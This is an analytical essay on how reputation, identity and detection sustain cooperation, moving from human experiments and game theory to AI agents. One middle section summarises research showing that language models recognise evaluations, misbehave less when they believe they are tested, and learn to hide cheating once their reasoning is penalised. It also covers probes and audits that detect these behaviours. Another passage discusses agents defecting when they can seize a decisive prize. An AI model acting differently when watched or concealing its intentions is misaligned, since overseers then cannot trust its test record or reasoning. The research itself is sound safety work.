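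In Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game, strategic players earned more than the rest, which fits this view. If strategic people also did better in small bands of foragers, selection would have favored skill at managing appearances.

But Hanson's account is a broad interpretation of history and would be hard to test. It also has to explain why psychopaths, who come closest to his successful pretender, are a small minority. One possible reason, based on Frank's model, is that pretending to be honest brings smaller gains as pretenders become more common. Another may be that, as Baumard and colleagues argue, the surest way to seem fair is to be fair.

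Selection for clever deception does not imply that deceivers replaced everyone else. If cheats become more skillful, honest people benefit from getting better at catching them, and both groups can become more intelligent without either dying out. Even if Hanson is right about what made people clever, he may be wrong about how many of them only pretend to be good.

### AI agents that promise well and recognize tests

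Frank's theory relies on a link between what people feel, how they look and what they do. Nobody has shown that a language model's assurances have a similar link to its conduct. A model can write a warm, detailed promise with almost no effort, whether or not the agent using it will keep the promise. This takes an untrustworthy agent about as much effort as a trustworthy one, so the promise cannot be used to tell them apart. The hesitation that gives a person away in the envelope game is also either missing or something a developer can add or remove.

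Tests of behavior would be more informative if the agent could not tell that it was being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People scored 0.92. This shows that models could often recognize a test when asked to, but not that they behaved differently because of it.

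Bronson Schoen and colleagues found evidence of the second in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against covert misconduct before acting, and its rate of such misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced misconduct while the opposite belief increased it. A model that behaves better when it thinks someone is checking resembles an opportunist, whatever the cause. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

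These experiments used models from 2025, and more capable ones may recognize tests more often. Suppose an agent would misbehave on 20% of real occasions but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, its record will show misbehavior in only 4% of them, a fifth of the real rate.

### What inspection of AI agents could add

An examiner can run copies of an AI agent through the same situation many times with small changes, which is impossible with a person. If the agent in the example misbehaves in 4% of tests, ten independent tests have a 34% chance of catching it and a hundred have a 98% chance. But repetition helps only if the examiner can make tests that look like real work. If the tests all contain the same clue and the agent recognizes 99.9% of them as tests, a hundred have about a 2% chance of catching it.

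Stored logs can help with this because they record what an agent did on real occasions. A partner can search them later for misconduct missed at the time, which raises q, the chance that cheating becomes known. A model's written reasoning can also reveal its intentions, but developers can make this evidence unreliable by training on it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat.

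Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a Llama model as it gave honest and deceptive answers. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the detector caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, far more than people catch by listening to one another.

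The detector's flags would be less reliable where deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, it would flag about 10 honest answers for every deceptive one it caught. It also detects deception only in a particular answer, whereas someone choosing a partner wants to know how the agent will behave later. The detector may find nothing in an agent that has no present intention to deceive, even if that agent cheats later.

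In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to inspecting character. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This suggests that access helps, but the experiment used one model with one planted goal, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

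If inspection became reliable, it could change the balance in Frank's model, because many users could share the cost of examining one agent. Suppose an audit costs 1,000 and its result holds for 10,000 dealings with identical copies. The cost per dealing is then 0.1 instead of 1, and honest agents could make up 97.5% of the population before anyone stopped inspecting. This is still conjecture. No experiment has shown that an audit can certify how an agent will behave in situations the auditors did not think of, and current methods reveal far less than programs would learn by reading each other's code in full. A patient cheat could also pass every inspection and wait for a last round, when it would lose nothing by cheating.

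## When identities can be dropped, bought or copied

A cheat who is caught can sometimes avoid the consequences by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. After the group drove her out, she turned up in others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and later claimed to be dying of AIDS. In another case, someone who said she was a 15-year-old girl deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many parents stopped posting afterwards. The group began checking that members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

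### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large community meet at random and play a donation game in which the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Some members leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done. But members can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

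If names were permanent, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Everyone could help newcomers and members in good standing, and refuse anyone who had broken this rule in the previous round. A cheat would gain 1 in one round and lose 2 in the next. When new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone helps.

The community could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This deters even people who can change identities, but a single mistake or malicious member then ends cooperation for everyone. Shorter collective punishments don't solve the problem in a large community, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

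The remaining option is to treat newcomers worse. Established members help one another, and so do newcomers, but an established member who meets a newcomer sometimes accepts help and gives none. If one member in ten leaves after each round, established members have to do this about 58% of the time so that a cheat who gains 1 can expect to lose 1 by starting again as a newcomer. Average earnings then fall from 1 a round to about 0.95.

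Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better when the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes. Established members must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again, so the best the community can do is create that difference in the way that reduces total earnings least. The table shows what happens when an established member meets a newcomer.

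| | Newcomer earns | Established member earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both help** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Only the newcomer helps** | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Neither helps** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the newcomer helps, the newcomer loses 2 compared with normal cooperation and the established member gains 1, so the pair loses 1. If neither helps, each loses 1, so the pair loses 2. Graser and colleagues' model opens with a round without cooperation, which is more wasteful but works where nobody has a public record.

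Dues take various forms. eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, but ship to established buyers immediately. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

Suppose cheating yields an extra 5 and a newcomer earns 2 less per round during probation. If probation lasts two rounds, a cheater who returns under a new name loses 4 and is still 1 ahead. If it lasts three rounds, the cheater loses 6 and ends up 1 behind, but every honest newcomer also loses 6. If a round is normally worth 3, that loss is a tenth of normal earnings for someone who stays 20 rounds and half for someone who stays four.

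Probation has to be longer if some cheating goes unnoticed. If others discover only half of it, a cheat loses 3 on average from a three-round probation, which is less than the 5 gained. The community then needs six rounds, and each newcomer loses 12. When new names are free, V in the earlier rule q × V > g can be no larger than what a player loses by starting again.

### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

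The community could instead charge a fee for each name and let newcomers take part on equal terms. The fee isn't wasted, since somebody receives the money, but it affects rich and poor members differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters 100 times as much to a poor member as to a rich one. To deter a rich member from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee must be at least 100. A poor member can expect to earn only 10 during their entire stay, so would never join.

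Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs one new name for each person without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members can check the signature, but nobody, including the intermediary, can tell whose name it is. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust them if they do.

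Members can immediately trust a newcomer who has such a name, because the newcomer cannot get another. This restores nearly full cooperation without excluding the poor. But it depends on an intermediary that never issues two names to one person, and a determined cheat could still get more names by borrowing other people's identities.

Privacy depends on how widely each name applies. A seller may not want to use the same name for sex toys and children's toys. But if sellers use a separate name for each kind of auction, someone who has cheated in one can start afresh in another.

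### What a good name was worth on eBay

In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured how much less buyers would pay a newcomer for the same honest service. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established vintage postcard dealer with over 2,000 more positive ratings than negative ones. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new names. He gave all buyers the same service and listed the two lots in each pair in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the experiment.

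After excluding two pairs because of a pricing error, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The evidence for a difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044 in a one-sided test). The established seller also sold 63% of his lots, compared with 56% for the new ones, but this difference could be due to chance. The new sellers collected up to 17 positive ratings each, with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay them.

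Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers instead of the public ratings. About 17% of the people who bid on his lots had rated him before the experiment, compared with 11% of those who bid on the new sellers' lots.

A discount this small may not deter cheats. A seller who accepts $15 and keeps the postcards gains about $15. At $1.20 a sale, the seller would have to make 13 sales under a new name to lose that much. This estimate leaves out unsold lots and the risk that eBay would investigate the fraud, but someone who planned only a few more sales would lose little from the discount itself.

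In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and gave each seller one or two negative ratings. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair from a seller with negative ratings and the other from a seller without. The sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and there was no clear difference in what buyers would pay.

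Buyers had good reason to pay attention to these ratings. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings went on to have problems in 0.7% of sales if they had no earlier complaint, and in 2.5% if they had one. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score beside each lot and never clicked through to the complaints. eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that negative ratings affected prices only after that change. But the second experiment was small, and its complaints came from accounts with no ratings of their own, so buyers may have seen the complaints and not believed them.

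### Buying a good name

Someone who wants to avoid probation may be able to buy an established name. A restaurant can keep its name and its regular customers after the owner and the chef have gone. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarizes their record. Customers cannot see when a name changes hands. In the model, a market for names always exists, and no equilibrium has only good firms buying good names.

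If customers believed that only good firms bought good names, they would pay full price to any firm with such a name and blame poor results on bad luck. Bad firms would then find the name worth buying too. A good record can therefore remain valuable while becoming less informative about the people now using it. It doesn't become meaningless, though. In a later version of the model, from Tadelis's *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

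The trade helps cheats when a name sells for less than they gain by ruining it. With a three-round probation in the earlier example, an established name saves a newcomer 6, so buyers will pay up to 6 for one. A cheat who pays 6 for a name and gains 5 by ruining it loses 1. But if many departing members sell their names for 3, a cheat gains 2 each time, and probation no longer deters cheating.

The trade also gives members a reason to behave well before they leave. Cheating in the last round would gain them 5 but destroy a name they could have sold for 6. In *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis considers opportunistic sellers, who can choose how to behave and whose names can outlive them. Filipovich (2000), however, asked whether the chance to sell a name reduces cheating towards the end of a seller's career, and found in several models that the trade did not improve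 outcomes and could make them worse.

A scrupulous agent may be unwilling to sell its name secretly, because the sale would mislead the buyer's customers about whom they were dealing with. It then gives up money that an opportunist would collect.

### Using many names at once

Cheats can also use several names at once, for example to praise themselves. This is called a Sybil attack. If six of a seller's ten genuine ratings are good, 90 false accounts that each leave a good rating raise the share of good ratings from 60% to 96%.

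Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how computers in a network without a central authority could tell whether two names belonged to different parties. One method is to require a solved puzzle for each name within a time limit. But if the weakest honest computer can solve one puzzle in time, an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power can solve 1,000 and pose as 1,000 parties. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or even a weak attacker could use one computer to solve the puzzles for several names in turn.

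Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If any three members can admit another, an attacker with three identities can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that the attack is always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. But according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must make sure that each party gets only one identity, which in practice means checking by hand or in person. It must also cancel identities that are lost or stolen.

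Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, examined whether a better way of calculating reputations could withstand the attack. According to Traupman, their main result is that any symmetric system is vulnerable. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the members' names. If 100 members have rated one another, an attacker can create 100 false members and have them rate one another in the same pattern. A symmetric system must then give each false member the same score as its genuine counterpart, so one false member will score as high as the most trusted genuine member.

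Systems that calculate reputation from one member's point of view can do better. Suppose Ann trusts Ben up to 5 from past dealings, and Ben trusts Cara up to 3. Ann then trusts Cara up to 3, the smaller of the two limits. If Cara creates 1,000 false members to praise her, her score with Ann stays at 3, because Ann has no reason to trust any of them except through Cara.

But Cara could vouch for the false members and give each a score of 3 with Ann. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, to prevent the most profitable attacks. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit what the attacker gains.

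Newcomers are again at a disadvantage, because an honest stranger starts with a score of 0 if neither Ann nor anyone she trusts has dealt with them.

### What carries the reputation of an AI agent

The owner of an AI agent can start 1,000 copies of it, retrain it overnight or delete it. A record of the agent's conduct is useful only if it is tied to something that lasts and affects how the agent will behave.

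In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying aircraft, where an identifier can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. After a crash, investigators want to know about the individual aircraft, its design, its manufacturer and the airline. An AI agent similarly has an instance, a model, a developer and an owner, and each could have a reputation.

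An instance is the easiest identity to replace. If a model cheats in 1% of its dealings and each instance has five dealings before it shuts down, about 95% of instances will finish with a clean record. If 1,000 of these instances share a record, it will contain about 50 cases of cheating. Identifying the instance helps an investigator find out what happened, but the threat of a bad record does little to deter an instance that is about to shut down.

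The model's record is more informative because all its instances have the same training. But their instructions and tools differ, and one owner can misuse a reputation that others depend on. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one of them instructs its agents to cheat for a gain of 5. If exposure causes a total loss of 1,000, shared equally among the businesses, the cheating business loses only 1.

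If a developer retrains a model without telling anyone, its users are in the same position as the customers Tadelis describes, who rely on a name without knowing that it has a new owner. They would be safer if each version had its own record. But a developer that released a corrected version every month would then always be a newcomer, and might put off fixing faults to keep its record.

Developers last longer than their models and can influence how every copy behaves. A developer that expects to sell models for years has much to lose if its models become known for dishonesty. It has less control over what owners tell the agents to do, and almost none over people who download a model and retrain it. Blaming the developer for everything would punish it for other people's decisions and leave the owners who made those decisions unpunished.

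The owner chooses the agent's task and usually keeps the proceeds. If all of an owner's agents share one record, the owner can't clear it by deleting an agent that has cheated. But an honest owner may adopt an unreliable model, and the owner's good record would then mislead customers. Customers therefore need to see the records of both the owner and the model version. The owner's record is better evidence of what the agent has been instructed to do, and the model's record is better evidence of whether it will follow those instructions.

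### Identifiers for AI agents

Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where AI systems could have a large impact, such as when they make financial transactions or contact real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves many practical questions open, including when an identifier should reveal who the user is, whether there should be a public registry, and how to get agents to use identifiers. One suggestion is that businesses require agents to use separate channels. Attackers might use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

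Developers have begun to build such systems. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to help agents from different companies work together. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it, and the publisher can sign the card cryptographically. A signature lets others check who published the card and keep a record under that name, though it isn't evidence that the agent is honest.

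A proposal from the same year for the Ethereum blockchain, *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, adds a public registry of feedback but has several of the older problems. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a good name can be sold. Transfers are public, but an owner could avoid making one by privately handing over the password-like key that controls the token. The proposal also acknowledges that false identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and leaves users to decide whose feedback to count. This is close to judging reputation from one member's point of view, and it puts newcomers at the same disadvantage.

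Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, suggest a scheme similar to Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names. A trusted issuer would give each person one credential, which they could use to prove they are a real person without revealing who they are, or to vouch for an AI agent. If all the agents a person vouched for on a given service shared a record, that person could not escape a bad record by making more copies. People would keep most of their privacy, but anyone unable to get a credential might be excluded, and some holders would probably rent theirs out.

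### Deposits and liability

An owner could also put down a deposit and lose it if the agent cheats. Friedman and Resnick mention this alternative to entry fees but note that it requires a central authority to judge misconduct. If cheating yields 5 and the authority can prove it half the time, a deposit of 12 makes the expected loss 6, the same as a six-round probation. Honest owners get the deposit back, so they lose only the interest, which at 5% is 0.60 a year, compared with the 12 that honest newcomers lose during probation.

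Copying makes a fixed deposit almost useless. An owner who puts down 12 and then runs 1,000 copies that all cheat at once gains 5,000 and loses at most 12. The deposit has to cover every dealing open at the same time, which here means 12,000. An honest owner with as many copies would pay 600 a year in interest, and one without 12,000 to spare could not operate on that scale.

Deposits work best where misconduct is easy to prove. People who help run the Ethereum network put down a deposit and lose part of it if they sign contradictory messages, which software can detect. It is much harder to prove that an agent gave a client deliberately poor advice, and an authority that made mistakes would take deposits from honest owners.

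Legal liability doesn't require owners to put up money in advance, and it can extend to their other property. But victims have to know who the owner is, or be able to find out through a court, so owners lose some privacy. A loss of 5 is too small for most victims to sue over. An owner can also operate through a company with few assets, and if the company has only 100, it can't repay the 5,000 that its agents have gained by cheating.

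Holding developers liable helps only with some kinds of harm. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, the kind a dishonest trading agent would usually cause.

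Lawmakers could require owners to insure their agents, so that victims receive compensation even if the owner has no money. Insurers would have reason to check how an agent behaves and to charge careless owners more. They would probably also charge more to owners with no record, so honest newcomers would pay their dues through higher premiums.

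## Single encounters and last moves

A permanent name and a complete record deter an agent from cheating only while it expects further dealings. A trader on the day before retirement and a traveler who will never come back have no future business to lose, so V is zero in the earlier rule, q × V > g.

### Why a known last round undoes the earlier ones

Suppose two opportunists play the donation game exactly ten times, with b = 3 and c = 1. In round ten, refusing to help saves 1 and nothing comes afterwards, so both refuse. In round nine, each knows that the other will refuse in round ten whatever happens, so helping now cannot earn anything later, and both refuse again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player earns 0 instead of the 20 they would have earned if both had always helped.

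Game theorists call this argument backward induction. It works for ten thousand rounds as well as for ten, but it requires selfish players who both know which round is the last. Each must also know that the other is an opportunist, and that the other knows these things.

The result changes if one player is known to help anyone who helped it in the previous round, even when the game is about to end. An opportunist facing this player does best to help for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. The opportunist earns 21. The other player is cheated in the last round but still earns 17, far more than it would have earned as a known opportunist.

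### How a little doubt makes opportunists cooperate

In experiments, people often cooperate for at least part of a game of fixed length. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that self-interested players may do this if one of them has a slight doubt about the other.

In their model, player 2 thinks there is a small chance that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, player 1 is an opportunist. If player 1 ever departs from tit-for-tat, player 2 knows that player 1 is an opportunist. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, so neither player earns anything more. An opportunistic player 1 therefore imitates tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain. Player 2 helps too, because both kinds of player 1 will return the help.

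In a game with ten rounds and a 40% chance that player 1 plays tit-for-tat, it is worthwhile for player 2 to help in round nine. Player 2 gives up 1 to help, and a tit-for-tat player will give back 3 in round ten, so the expected return is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. An opportunistic player 1 helps through round eight so that player 2 will still help in round nine, then cheats in round nine because player 2 will refuse in round ten anyway.

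| Player 1 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 17 | 21 |
| **Opportunist imitating tit-for-tat** | 19 | 15 |
| **Known opportunist** | 0 | 0 |

Much smaller doubts are enough in longer games. With these payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that player 1 is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 5/q + 2 rounds remain, where q is the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 being a tit-for-tat player. That threshold is 52 rounds if q is 10% and 502 if q is 1%. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1% chance keeps player 1 honest for about 95% of the rounds. This underestimates how long player 1 stays honest. In one case where cheating should occur only in the last round, the formula allows it in the last ten.

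Cooperation can last even when player 2 knows that player 1 is an opportunist, as long as player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 then keeps pretending not to be one, and player 2 pretends to believe it, because both gain. Kreps and colleagues show that this chain of uncertainty about what the other player knows can go on indefinitely. Cooperation lasts until near the end unless it is common knowledge that player 1 is an opportunist, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

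The outcome depends on what kind of good character the players have in mind. In another version, each player suspects that the other might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. Cooperation is then possible, though not guaranteed, but only if both players have this suspicion. If everyone knows that one player is an opportunist, even a partner who enjoys mutual cooperation expects to be cheated in the last round and won't cooperate in it, so cooperation unravels.

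*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it seemed to predict behavior well.

These results only partly favor scrupulous agents. Cooperation is profitable for everyone when some players might not be opportunists, but in the ten-round example the opportunist earns 19 and the tit-for-tat player it imitates earns 17.

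### Reputations that wear out

In Kreps and colleagues' model, everyone sees every act. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when others can only guess at an agent's conduct from its results, an opportunist gradually reveals itself and cannot keep a false reputation forever.

Suppose a firm serves a new customer in each round. The customer decides whether to trust the firm without seeing whether it is honest. The payoffs below come from the researchers' example, with the firm's payoff listed first.

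| | Customer trusts | Customer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is honest** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each customer leaves a public review. Suppose 80% of reviews are good when the firm is honest, and 40% when it cheats. If customers know that the firm is an opportunist, it can earn at most 1.5 a round on average, however patient it is. If they think it might be a firm that is always honest, a patient opportunist can expect to average close to 2 or more, as Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992.

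That average depends heavily on the early rounds. Suppose customers are 99% sure the firm is always honest, and believe an opportunist would cheat half the time. One bad review lowers their confidence only to 98%, so the firm loses almost nothing by cheating once. But if it cheats half the time, about 40 of its next 100 reviews will be bad, and customers will then put the chance that it is always honest below 0.3%.

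An opportunist cannot avoid this by always being honest. If customers expected both kinds of firm to behave identically, they would blame every bad review on bad luck. The opportunist would then lose nothing by cheating, so it would start cheating. Cripps and colleagues note that customers may therefore care how early they come, since early customers meet a firm that still has a reputation to protect.

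This favors scrupulous firms, because the mathematics implies that customers also eventually become certain that an honest firm is honest. That may take a long time, though, and customers must be sure that the firm has not changed. If a name can pass to a new owner, as in Tadelis's models, customers never finish learning. Cripps and colleagues point to such models, in which a firm's character can change, to explain how reputations last. Reputations can also last when customers see every act, because a single lapse would expose an opportunist, who may therefore never risk one.

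### Why people help strangers they will never see again

Many people tip waiters in foreign cities they never expect to revisit, an example from *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that such generosity arises because it is hard to know that an encounter is the last. Two people might meet again as long as both are alive.

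An agent can make two mistakes: helping in an encounter that turns out to be the only one, which loses it c, or refusing at the start of what would have been a long relationship, which loses it the relationship. With b = 3 and c = 1, a relationship of five rounds with a tit-for-tat player is worth 10 to an agent that helps and 3 to one that refuses. The agent therefore loses 1 by the first mistake and 7 by the second, so helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is more than one in eight.

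Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent met one partner and received an unreliable clue about whether the encounter would be repeated. Agents either cooperated by playing tit-for-tat or defected in every round. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they believed the encounter would not be repeated.

This changed as the agents evolved. In one set of runs, an agent that believed an encounter was a single one was wrong 16% of the time. Such agents ended up cooperating 87% of the time when repeated encounters lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. When they were wrong only 7% of the time, they still cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round case. In other simulations, the agents' beliefs evolved instead of their response to them. These agents became so reluctant to conclude that an encounter was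 a single one that they cooperated in about 60% of single encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. The researchers expect the same logic to apply to agents that think nobody is watching.

The main objection is that the simulated agents could not recover from a bad start. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, repeated the simulations with additional strategies and found that cooperation in single encounters could almost disappear. Suppose an agent refuses to help in the first round, discovers that the relationship will last five rounds, and helps from then on. Its tit-for-tat partner refuses once in return and then resumes helping. The agent earns 3 − 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 instead of 10, so it loses 2 by its mistake instead of 7. With a 16% chance of meeting again, the expected loss is 0.32, less than the 0.84 it can expect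 to save by refusing.

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, make a similar criticism. Agents in their model could change their behavior as they learned more about how long a relationship would last, and cooperation in single encounters did not reliably evolve. They also argue that when such cooperation does evolve, it involves no bias. An agent that helps a stranger it has a 16% chance of meeting again is making the better bet, as the calculation above shows.

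Delton and Krasnow (2014) defended the theory with the example of a job candidate who declines to share a cab with a stranger at the airport. The stranger turns out to chair the department, and the candidate doesn't get the job. The example is fair, but it assumes that the chair never forgives the candidate. Raihani and Bshary suggest experiments to find out whether people forgive a partner who starts badly and then cooperates.

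Group competition, the main alternative explanation, also has problems. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and an experiment, and found that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation. People evidently help strangers, but it is still uncertain whether doing so benefited the helper in the past.

### Prizes too large for reputation to match

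Since q cannot exceed 1, an agent can expect to lose at most V by being found out. If exposure is certain, an agent with future business worth 40 does better not to cheat for a gain below 40. For a gain of 50, it does better to cheat even though it will be found out.

Some prizes also remove V. A company that gains a monopoly no longer needs its customers' good opinion, because they have nowhere else to go. A general who seizes power can ignore the allies he betrayed. In the games above, the last round comes at a fixed time or by chance, but an agent that can win such a prize decides when its last round comes.

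Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of success, and if it fails, the agent loses future business worth 40. The expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28. An opportunist would therefore pass up a prize of 50, which is worth 15 on average, but try for a prize of 200, which is worth 60.

Partners can learn little about this risk from a long record of honesty. If every temptation in an agent's past was worth less than 28, an opportunist and a scrupulous agent will have behaved identically. If partners can recognize a scrupulous agent beforehand, they may reward it well for its willingness to refuse a decisive prize, by entrusting it with more. They can't do much for it after a less scrupulous rival has won, because the rival may by then control whatever they would have used as a reward. Partners who can't judge character would do better to divide control among several agents, so that no single agent can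 win everything by cheating.

### When partners are light-years apart

Distance can have a similar effect on reputation. Suppose communities around stars 100 light-years apart help one another by sending useful information. The help takes 100 years to arrive, and a reply takes another 100. The sender relies on its partner to survive and keep the same values for two centuries.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that a community disappears or stops honoring its debts. After 200 years, the chance that it still repays help is about 37%. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile only if that chance is above one third, so direct reciprocity just survives a 200-year delay but fails at distances beyond about 110 light-years.

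Delay also reduces V for agents that care less about the distant future. If an agent values each year 1% less than the one before, a loss of 40 that begins in 200 years counts as a loss of only about 5 today, and the agent would weigh any gain from cheating now against that smaller loss. The agent could also cheat many communities before the first victim's warning reached the others.

The chance of exposure, q, probably falls too. A community that hears an accusation from 100 light-years away cannot easily check it, and the accused may have changed since. But nobody can call back a warning once it is sent, so the news might spread for as long as anyone keeps listening.

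For an agent that cares about all years equally and expects to last for millions of them, V could be enormous despite the delay. Reputation across such distances therefore depends more on patience and stability than on distance itself. Impatient or short-lived agents would deal with one another as if they would never meet again.

### Rewards that need no second meeting

Some single encounters contain enough decisions to work like repeated ones. Raihani and Bshary point out that traders in the past could probably hand over a little at a time and stop if the other side did, rather than having to exchange closed boxes and walk away. If two strangers divide an exchange with b = 3 and c = 1 into ten equal parts, one who withholds the last part gains only 0.1. The honest trader still earns 1.7, but would have lost 1 by handing over everything at once and getting nothing back. Some acts also benefit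 the person who does them even if nobody reciprocates, as when a driver clears snow that is blocking both her car and a stranger's.

In other encounters, each side makes only one decision. An agent can then profit from its character only if others can observe some of it beforehand, as in the one-shot envelope game.

The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his terms, a straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most, given what others do. A constrained maximizer keeps a mutually beneficial agreement even when she could gain by breaking it, provided she expects the other person to keep it. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer, because others would make agreements with her that they would not make with a straightforward maximizer.

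If people could read one another's character perfectly, Gauthier would clearly be right about the benefits of constrained maximization. Two constrained maximizers would earn 2 each in the donation game, and a straightforward maximizer would earn 0 because nobody would deal with her. If people could not read character at all, the straightforward maximizer would do better by breaking her agreements. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

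Suppose half of the population are constrained maximizers, and when two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time. If they mistake a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one 30% of the time, a constrained maximizer earns 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 on average, and a straightforward maximizer earns 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.45. The two types earn the same if constrained maximizers make this mistake 40% of the time.

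More generally, let r be the share of constrained maximizers, p the chance that two of them cooperate, and x the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximizer. With these payoffs, constraint pays when

p/x > (1 + 2r)/(2r)

The ratio has to exceed about 1.6 when 90% of people are constrained maximizers, 2 when half are, and 6 when only a tenth are. The experiments on detecting cheats suggest that a short conversation gives a ratio of about 1, which is too low however many people are constrained maximizers. They would need better evidence about each other, such as they would get from long acquaintance.

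Critics such as Derek Parfit also objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but not rational to act on it when the time comes. This dispute is about what rationality requires, and however it is resolved, a constrained maximizer gets the reward as long as others can see that she will keep her word.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs could in principle be far more transparent than people. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of making a move, and each program can read the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with coining the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

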